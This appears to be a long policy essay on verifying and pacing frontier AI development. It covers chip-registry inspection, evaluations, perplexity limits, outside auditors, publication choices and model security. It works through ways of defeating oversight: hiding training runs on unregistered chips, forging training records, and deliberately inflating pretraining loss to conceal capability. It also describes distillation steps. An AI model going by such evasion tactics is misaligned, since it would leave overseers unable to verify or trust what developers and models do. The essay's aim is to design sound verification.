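| Model with 280 billion parameters | 1 × 10²⁵ | 771 | 77,200 |
| Model with 1 trillion parameters | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

Large training runs are the easiest to detect because they use more chips. Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could police medium-sized runs in a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. But the number of inspections needed grows with the world's stock of chips, and better algorithms will let developers reach a given capability with smaller runs, which are harder to detect.

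Shavit promises detection only for training runs at least twice as large as the rule allows. A snapshot from early in a forbidden run doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped at that point.

### What defeats the calculation

The 95 per cent figure depends on the registry being complete and the records being genuine. This table shows how it changes when they aren't.

| What the developer does | Share of records that reveal the violation | Chance that 300 samples find one |
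|---|---|---|
| Hides nothing | 1% | 95% |
| Moves half of the run to unregistered chips | 0.5% | 78% |
| Forges nine in ten incriminating records | 0.1% | 26% |
| Moves the whole run to unregistered chips | 0% | 0% |

More inspections would restore the chance of detection in the two middle cases, but no number of inspections would find a run that leaves no trace in the registry. By 2023 manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and governments may be unable to locate them. Two companies can also share a run so that each uses only a small part of its stock, which means inspectors must treat all owners as one pool.

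Forgery is a serious problem because nobody has proved that checks on training records are secure. Researchers have already fooled an early version of the method that checks records by repeating short stretches of training. A government might also be willing to spend more to forge a record than the original run cost.

Some defences against forgery are simple. If every run has to start from weights generated by an agreed random procedure, a developer can't disguise one long run as several short ones. The developer could also log a hash of its data and settings before training starts, when it can't yet know which weights the chips will record. This works less well for reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of the data during training. Inspectors can keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that a forger doesn't know what to prepare for.

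Even certain detection won't deter a developer unless it also leads to a penalty, such as a fine or loss of business. Suppose a secret run is worth $1 billion and the developer keeps the model even if inspectors catch it. To deter the run, the penalty must exceed about $1.05 billion if the chance of detection is 95 per cent, and about $3.9 billion if it is 26 per cent.

Chip monitoring does nothing to contain a dangerous model once it exists, because anyone who copies the weights can run it on ordinary hardware that no registry covers.

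### What is ready to use

Parts of the system exist. Nvidia has used signed chip software to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards. By 2023 Google had an open design for the component that checks a chip's software, and several large chip designers had agreed to adopt a shared one. But in 2025 Bucknall and colleagues still described methods for verifying the use of AI hardware as being at an early stage. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference, named engineering and integration as the main barrier to hardware that can block unauthorised work. The sampling figures therefore describe what a finished system could do. Its hardest part, a forgery-resistant check on training records, began as an open research problem.

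Companies have their own reasons to buy secure chips, which help prevent theft of expensive models and reassure cloud customers about their data. Chipmakers might also regain export markets if they could show how buyers use their chips. A funder adds more by paying people to develop checks on training records, try to forge those records, and practise inspections in working data centres.

Even a perfect record of how a company used its computing power wouldn't show whether it was doing safety research. Gan considers identifying safety research harder than separating training from inference, because legitimate safety work can also advance capability. With RLHF, for example, the same chips and almost the same program serve both purposes. An inspector who saw the training data could often tell which purpose a run served, but couldn't decide how to classify a project that served both.

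Chip monitoring is better suited to proving that a developer has limited its training runs than to proving that it has done worthwhile safety research, and this affects which rules are worth making. A company can meet a minimum share for safety research by relabelling work it would have done anyway. A limit on the size of a training run leaves much less to argue about, because inspectors need to measure only how much computing power the run used.

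### Tests that become targets

A developer can comply with a limit on computing power and still build something dangerous, so outsiders also need to know what its models can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack with and without help from a model. The difference in their success rates measures how much the model helps. Some developers have stated in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, so a test that reveals one of these abilities can be a reason to stop. Like audits for hidden goals, these tests restrain a reckless developer only if someone outside the company can act on the results.

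A test can also speed up progress by giving developers something to aim at, which Bucknall and colleagues call benchmark-chasing. Developers can quickly reach the highest scores a difficult test allows, as they did with MMLU, a test of broad knowledge that a team led by the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks published in 2020. Understanding AI reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent, GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. Companies then stopped reporting their scores, presumably because the scores had stopped rising. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93 per cent.

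These scores don't show how much of the progress MMLU caused. Models were improving at most things over the same years, and companies would have found other tests to advertise. A benchmark's effect on progress is probably larger when a program can score the answers automatically, because developers can then train on similar tasks and reward success. As Bucknall and colleagues note, a test of a safety property might do good if it led companies to compete on safety.

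Tests of dangerous abilities are riskier. A precise score for skill at cyberattacks, for example, would help someone trying to build a model to carry them out. Evaluators also look for ways to get the best performance out of a model, such as asking it to think step by step, and those methods may be more useful to other developers than the test itself.

Song and colleagues recommend arrangements in which the evaluator has no access to the model's weights and the developer doesn't know exactly which tests the evaluator runs. The first restriction protects the model from theft, and the second makes it harder for the developer to train for the tests. Before paying for a new evaluation, a funder should ask which decision the result could change and who has agreed to make that decision. If no decision depends on the result, a difficult public test may do little except give developers a new goal.

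### Perplexity as a limit

Developers could also agree on limits in advance, but they would need a measure that applies to all of them. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, and cross each one only after they get better at understanding and monitoring AI (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

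Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from a very large body of data. Researchers usually report its logarithm, which they also call the loss:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n

Each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss. Better models have lower loss and perplexity. A model that always gives the right token a 25 per cent chance has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4.

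A limit on perplexity would catch some progress that a limit on computing power misses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who prefers a perplexity limit because companies now gain much of their speed by using computing power more efficiently. Using perplexity also creates no new target, because pretraining is already meant to reduce it.

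Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining loss figures for 13 models, measured on code kept out of the training data, although the figures give competitors a clearer picture of the company's progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Outsiders could not have measured this sevenfold acceleration without the company's data.

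Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the first detailed reply from a competitor. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's loss figures in return and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the details in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

Pretraining loss doesn't reflect anything a model learns from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability, GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, so it would reach a limit on loss sooner, even though it scores 137 on the same measure and o3 scores 149.

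A developer can also make its loss look worse while barely reducing the model's capabilities. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Suppose one token in 100 contains a Z, and a developer trains its model to give those tokens about 1/22,000 of their normal probability. Each one then adds an extra 10 to the sum, so the average loss rises by 0.1. If the units are the same as in OpenAI's figures, this would hide about four and a half years of progress at the old rate, or about eight months at the new one. Inspectors would soon notice a missing letter, but a developer could spread the same increase in loss over many rare words.

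Kaplan's last objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from their developers' intentions. Anthropic trains models on thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, called environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

These objections count against using perplexity alone, which Pachocki didn't propose. He listed several weaknesses himself, including that companies are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't capture progress outside pretraining. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues, who write for the AI Futures Project, prefer other ways to slow development but could accept perplexity limits as part of a larger system.

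Chip monitoring could provide another part of the verification. The training records Shavit proposes would show how much reinforcement learning a developer had done, so an agreement could limit that as well as pretraining. Inspectors should also be suspicious of a model whose loss is far higher than its computing power and data would predict. Without outside access, a perplexity limit mostly restrains developers who report their scores honestly.

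### Outside assessors and auditors

In late 2026, AI companies began to give outsiders more of this access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed publishing how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. It also announced a plan to embed outside evaluators to check such figures.

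On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In mid-November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, a non-profit that develops tools for examining AI systems. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

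METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early example of how much redaction can matter. It examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could accelerate other developers.

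That is a legitimate reason, since an audit that showed competitors how to speed up their research would itself be a capability spillover. But readers have to trust METR on how the evidence supports the conclusions, and METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended on them, so readers at least know what they can't check. A second assessor or a government office could examine the same evidence in private, reducing the need for trust without helping competitors.

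The companies agreed to these arrangements voluntarily, and a reckless developer can refuse them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence goes a little further. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that, under the accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so auditors may start work before they have an agreed standard to audit against.

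The accord is also voluntary and doesn't cover developers in other countries. Its audits could still favour careful developers if customers, insurers or government buyers began to require a good result. But if every company hires an undemanding auditor, careful and reckless companies will get the same certificate.

### What rivals could work on together

Agreements between countries are also difficult to verify, because neither side will trust equipment that the other has built alone. Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States explained the basic design of its code locks for nuclear weapons to the Soviet Union. The locks were simple enough to describe without revealing how the weapons worked.

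Bucknall and colleagues looked for areas of AI safety with the same advantage. For each of four kinds of work, they asked whether cooperation could advance AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or create chances for sabotage.

| Area | Main risks of cooperating | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Inspectors may learn about hardware and security; a partner may hide a way to fake compliance | Easier |
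| Shared protocols and standards | Countries may bend the standards to suit their own companies | Easier |
| Shared infrastructure | Computers and software for safety research can also advance capability | Harder |
| Evaluations | Tests may reveal security secrets or ways to get more out of a model | Harder |

Verification does well because it usually confirms a claim that the other side has already made. For example, an inspector who checks a declared number of chips doesn't need to know what the developer has discovered with them. To guard against hidden weaknesses in the tools, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing them in the open and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. They don't advise against cooperation in the harder areas, where some projects, such as testing models for biased answers, carry little risk.

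The Singapore Consensus grew out of a conference in April 2025 with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including China and the United States. It lists areas of research without ranking them, and marks some as being of "mutual interest", meaning that competitors may gain by sharing the results. These include certain verification mechanisms, standards for managing risk, thresholds for unacceptable risk and records of serious incidents. Aircraft manufacturers already share such records.

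Both documents therefore favour verification and common standards. Their positions on evaluations are compatible if rivals share the results of tests for dangerous abilities but keep the methods to themselves. Bucknall and colleagues put evaluations in the harder group, while the Consensus includes them among its areas of mutual interest. But the Consensus mainly covers the sharing of warnings, as when a country discovers that a new model would help criminals everywhere, and it cautions that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be too sensitive to share.

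The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Consensus cites Bucknall and colleagues as its source for areas of mutual interest, and at least five people, including Yoshua Bengio and Robert Trager, contributed to both. Neither document estimates how much any kind of cooperation would reduce risk. Bucknall and colleagues judged only how dangerous it would be to cooperate, so a funder can use their ranking to see where a joint project is likely to meet the least resistance, but not whether governments would use what it produced.

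## Deciding what to publish, share and protect

Rivals who cooperate on safety still have to decide which results to share, and every research team faces a similar decision when it finishes a project. Publication is very hard to undo, because somebody will have a copy of the paper even if its authors withdraw it.

### Four questions in order

1. Who could use the result for safety? List the developers, assessors and regulators who would act on it.
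2. Who could use it for speed? Include developers who would ignore the safety part.
3. How soon would others find it? Secrecy delays a result only until somebody else gets there.
4. Can its parts be separated? A project may produce a method, a set of data, a test and a finding, and these can go to different people.

The first two questions are enough to decide the easy cases. If many developers could use a result for safety and nobody could use it to speed up capability research, the team should publish it. The third question matters when a result is useful for both. Suppose publication would make everyone's capability research 2 per cent faster until somebody else found the same result. If the rediscovery took a year, publication would bring AGI about a week closer, which would add about 0.06 percentage points of risk in the earlier example of 25 years of serial work. If it took three months,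 AGI would be less than two days closer.

Competitors find a result sooner once they know it exists. OpenAI announced its o1 reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining its training method. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on many tests, and published how it trained the model.

### What each option costs

| Option | When it fits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
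| Open publication | The result has little use for speed, or others are about to find it | Most readers in machine learning care more about capability than safety |
| Delay | The team hasn't yet worked out where the result leads | Others have less time to build on it and may duplicate it |
| Partial release | The useful and dangerous parts come apart | Outsiders can't check the missing part, and competitors learn that something works |
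| Sharing with selected developers | Careful developers need the result and reckless ones would use it for speed | Someone may leak it, and newcomers and critics never see it |
| Secrecy | The result would speed up AI a lot and nobody else is close | Nobody outside can correct it or learn from it |

Selective sharing gets riskier as more groups receive a result. If each group has a 5 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 14 per cent with three groups and 40 per cent with ten. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them on a public forum. Guest and colleagues suggest sharing some findings only with people who work on safeguards, but think this will often be the wrong choice because it makes a finding harder to scrutinise and build on.

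### MIRI's secrecy by default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that Nate Soares then ran, chose one of the strictest publication policies. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Soares announced that the institute would keep most results internal unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit.

MIRI was looking for clearer concepts for thinking about AI, and couldn't predict what else those concepts might lead to. Soares said they might be like interval arithmetic, which keeps errors under control by calculating upper and lower limits for each result, but doesn't make computers faster. In that case, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible. But they might be more like probability theory, which was central to the invention of machine learning, even though people can ignore it when they run an image classifier.

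The policy was also meant to help the researchers think. Several had noticed that they avoided ideas whose consequences they hadn't checked, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. Under the new policy, they could discuss an idea with colleagues first and consider its dangers before publishing it. MIRI expected to get less outside feedback and have more difficulty attracting staff and donors, but thought its research would go faster overall.

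Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, welcomed an AI research group's experiment in going silent because others would learn what happens, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018).

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the secret project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". In that project, MIRI had looked for a basis for AI that didn't depend on gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used to train current models. Soares didn't know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory. Most of MIRI's other work was also still undisclosed, though it had published some theoretical research. In 2023 MIRI made policy and communications its priorities, and *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) covers MIRI's decision to part ways with its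 researchers who worked on the theory of agents.

The failure is weak evidence against secrecy, because the project might have failed in public too. But secrecy made the failure less useful to everyone else. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* says that in some research areas hardly anybody knows what MIRI tried, what worked and what didn't. Another team could spend years on an approach that MIRI already knows doesn't work. Clark's experiment also produced little data, since outsiders can't tell what the policy protected. A team that keeps results secret should therefore set a date for reviewing whether to publish them, starting with those from approaches it has abandoned.

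### Whether interpretability needs special caution

Some interpretability researchers favour a milder policy, in which a team assesses each result before deciding who should see it. General insights into how networks compute are the riskiest, because they may suggest a better design, as the study of induction heads did for H3. A probe for one property is less risky, and another example of a known mechanism is less risky still. The team would first show the riskiest results to a few people it trusts and publish the rest widely. Even a team whose past papers were harmless would need to assess each new result, because a few results probably account for most of the effect on capabilities.

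Critics reply that researchers don't need to be cautious about publishing interpretability work in general. They argue that publication helps safety more than capabilities because so few people work on interpretability by comparison. They also think people who aren't trying to improve capabilities rarely do so by accident, since thousands of others are trying hard and find it difficult. By analogy, physicists have reason to hide a specific result about nuclear fission, but not all of physics just because some of it might help to build a bomb. Supporters of caution answer that the scientists who studied fission weren't working on weapons either.

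The critics have a better argument about tools. An insight can stay useful when only a few people know it, but software improves when thousands of people use it, report faults and add features. Keeping an interpretability library secret would therefore do more harm than keeping a single idea secret.

A stricter view is that a team should work on something else if the result would be too dangerous to publish. This makes sense when another project would be about as useful, but it could rule out the deep understanding that Soares thinks alignment needs. He would prefer a network across several organisations, whose members share freely with each other and promise not to use what they learn to advance capabilities.

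By 2023, Anthropic was deciding case by case whether to publish its research. It treated no research area as automatically safe to publish, weighed the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI development, and had a formal review for difficult cases. It thought explaining its criteria in detail would be irresponsible.

The critics seem right about most results, and case-by-case review needn't be much of a burden if reviewers approve those results quickly. A reviewer could ask the team to name a specific way somebody would use the result to develop AI faster, and approve publication at once if nobody can think of one. But when a company keeps its review criteria secret, outsiders can't tell whether it is withholding dangerous results or commercially valuable ones.

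### Safety methods that never leave the company

Companies can also do harm by keeping a useful safety method to themselves. *On closed-door AI safety research* (2025) calls this safety hoarding when the motive is commercial. A company may want customers to believe that only its models are safe, or hope to be the only one ready when the law gets stricter. If a method is too expensive to use, publishing it would lead people to ask why the company doesn't use it. Describing a danger that has no known solution is also bad publicity.

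Evidence about what companies do comes mostly from individuals:

- OpenAI: Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in 2025 that most of its safety work went unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, thought that most work on existential risk did come out, but Steven Adler, another former employee, had met resistance to publishing such work.
- Google DeepMind: the Financial Times reported in 2025 that the company held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months.
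- Anthropic: one researcher described a policy of publishing safety work even when this hurt the company commercially, although not everything came out. Another said that staff were generally free to publish, but that teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

These accounts show that companies keep some safety research to themselves, but they don't establish why. *On closed-door AI safety research* itself suggests that companies may leave most of it unpublished for ordinary reasons, such as lack of time. The motive is clearer in the self-driving car industry, where Sandhaus and colleagues found in 2025 that companies were reluctant to share crash data partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

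Keeping a safety fix private loses the most benefit when the fix is easy to adopt. Project C in the earlier risk calculation lowered total risk by 3 percentage points when everyone adopted it, but would lower it by only 0.6 points if the careful developer kept it private.

Letting a less careful company fail publicly may have some benefit. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", which strengthened the case for regulation. The incident might not have happened if xAI had used other companies' safety methods. But such a failure helps only when it is obvious and does little damage, and nobody can arrange for that in advance.

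In March 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying advances in capability. The published terms don't appear to cover methods for dealing with those problems. The outside assessors who now work inside some AI companies could report that a company has a useful safety method it hasn't shared, without describing the method.

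### Giving safety methods to the leader

Demski goes further, arguing that if somebody else is certain to build superintelligence before you and your allies, you should give them whatever safety methods you have, even if those methods also improve capability. The earlier formula shows why. If the careful developer has a 60 per cent chance of leading, a method that cuts the reckless developer's risk by 2 points lowers total risk by 0.8 of a point. If the reckless developer is certain to lead, total risk falls by the full 2 points, and sharing the method can't reduce the careful developer's chance of leading, which is already zero.

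The argument depends on the leader using the method for safety. It is also much weaker if the race is still open, because spillover could then help the reckless developer win. Demski accepts that sharing could do harm if the danger comes from something other than plausible but wrong safety research.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader could also ask for something in return for sharing its research. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes a bargain in which a country that is behind agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The bargain is modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons agree not to seek them and get help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, but only nine have, though military alliances also help explain this.

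Money wouldn't work as well as shared knowledge. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop once it is too far ahead for the weaker side to catch up, so the weaker side has no reason to agree. If the leader pays everything at once, the weaker side can take the money and keep racing. Shared knowledge keeps the weaker side close enough to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its promise. In Stafford and Trager's game-theoretic model, such a deal can survive even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

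When winning is very valuable, the deal works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too large nor too small. A country that is far behind poses too little threat for the leader to offer it anything, while one that is almost level presumably has too good a chance of winning to give up.

The model also assumes that both sides agree on what counts as a unit of research, which would be hard in practice. One solution is for the leader to hand over all its research up to a certain date. Some critics of the nuclear treaty think its help with civilian nuclear technology spread weapons technology, and general AI research would be at least as hard to restrict to peaceful uses.

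A leader in AI development can trade research for concessions from a weaker rival only if it hasn't published that research. This is a reason to hold back something like a more efficient training method, but a bad reason to withhold a safety fix, because the rival's systems would stay dangerous during the negotiations. If the rival promised to limit its training runs in return, chip monitoring could help check that it kept the promise.

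### Security as a research investment

None of these choices means much if a reckless developer can simply take the result. Let t be the chance that a reckless developer steals a careful leader's model and uses it recklessly, so that the risk rises from c to r. Total risk is then

R = p·[(1 − t)·c + t·r] + (1 − p)·r

With the earlier values of 0.6 for p, 0.10 for c and 0.40 for r, total risk is 22 per cent if theft is impossible and 25.6 per cent if t is 20 per cent. Halving t through better security would lower total risk by 1.8 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for Project A's audit tool. The formula probably exaggerates the benefit of security, because a thief also needs chips and skilled staff to make full use of a stolen model.

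Better security does little to advance AI capabilities, and it protects the benefit of a careful developer's other safety work. It also helps when a reckless developer adopts it, because anyone who steals from that developer may be even more reckless. But it slows research by limiting what staff can see and copy, and it can make outside assessment harder.

Companies will pay for much of this security work themselves because their models are valuable. They have less reason to consider the harm a thief would do to everyone else, so they will probably spend too little. Outside funding adds the most when it pays for tools any developer can use, experts who try to break in, and ways for assessors to examine a model without being able to copy it.

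### How weights and methods get out

Model weights and training methods need different protection because weights are much larger. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. A thief who could send out only 100 kilobytes a second without being noticed would need nearly eight months to copy it. A training method, by contrast, may be short enough to send in a message or explain in a conversation.

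Outsiders who break into a company's systems can do damage without reaching the model weights. Staff may describe training methods in internal messages, so the company has to protect its ordinary business systems as well as the computers that store its models.

Insiders can steal secrets without breaking in. OpenAI found a recording device in one of its San Francisco offices on about 30 September 2026, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). Prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with planting it to record confidential conversations about the company's technology. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that the device was allegedly hidden inside toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that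 anyone had accessed its weights. Limits on copying large files would not stop a device like this.

Staff also carry knowledge with them when they change jobs. California, where several leading companies are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes a former member of OpenAI's technical staff as saying that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". Geoffrey Irving's earlier move from OpenAI to DeepMind, before Sparrow, shows that safety methods spread this way too. A company can tell fewer people about its most sensitive methods, but trying to stop all moves between companies would also keep safety knowledge from its competitors.

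The last route needs no access to the company at all. A competitor can copy much of a model's behaviour by training on its outputs, which researchers call distillation:

1. Send the stronger model a large number of prompts.
2. Save its answers.
3. Train a weaker model to give the same answers.

In March 2023, Stanford researchers used 52,000 examples generated by OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to turn a small LLaMA model into an assistant called Alpaca, for less than $600. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. At 1,000 tokens per answer and $15 per million tokens, that many answers would cost about $240,000, which is very little for a company that trains large models.

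Someone who copies a model by training on its answers can keep the useful ones and leave out the refusals. To make this harder, developers can check who their customers are and look for suspicious patterns of use. They can also hide the model's written reasoning, because it is especially useful for training a copy. OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons for hiding o1's reasoning from users. But hiding the reasoning also prevents independent researchers from reading it, so developers that do this should still let outside assessors see it.

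### An audit tool and a better grader

Suppose there are two equally strong careful developers, who together have a 60 per cent chance of leading, and one reckless developer. The audit tool is Project A from the earlier risk calculation. The better grader judges long arguments. A careful developer can use it to do better safety research, which lowers that developer's risk by 1 point. The reckless developer would use it only to improve its products.

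If only careful developers have the grader, it also helps them stay ahead. The chance that a careful developer leads rises by half a percentage point for each one that has it. If everyone has the grader, nobody gains a lead. In each case, the grader brings AGI about nine days closer, which adds about 0.1 percentage points of risk. The table shows how far total risk falls, in percentage points.

| Who gets the result | Audit tool | Better grader |
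|---|---|---|
| One careful developer | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Both careful developers | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Everyone | 1.1 | 0.5 |

Careful developers, assessors and regulators could all use the audit tool to make AI safer, but almost nobody could use it to build AI faster. Companies neglect this kind of work, so nobody else is likely to publish it soon. The team should therefore publish the method and how often it fails. The team can share some of its detectors and test models only with outside assessors, so that developers can't train their models to pass every test.

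The grader is useful for safety, but any developer could also use it for speed by training on what it accepts. The third question matters most here. Companies want better graders, so one of them may well find the same method within months. Sharing the method only with careful developers is better in this example, but their advantage lasts only until competitors have it. The team could immediately publish its expert ratings of safety arguments and the grader's error rates. It could share the training method with careful developers first, then publish it after six months or as soon as somebody else does.

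While the method is secret, the team shouldn't offer the grader as a public service, because a competitor could collect its ratings and train a copy. The team should also make developers promise to use the grader for safety research, and ask the assessors working inside those companies to check that they do. In the example, if both careful developers used it only to go faster, the benefit of sharing it with them would fall from 0.8 of a point to 0.2, which is less than half the benefit of giving it to everyone.
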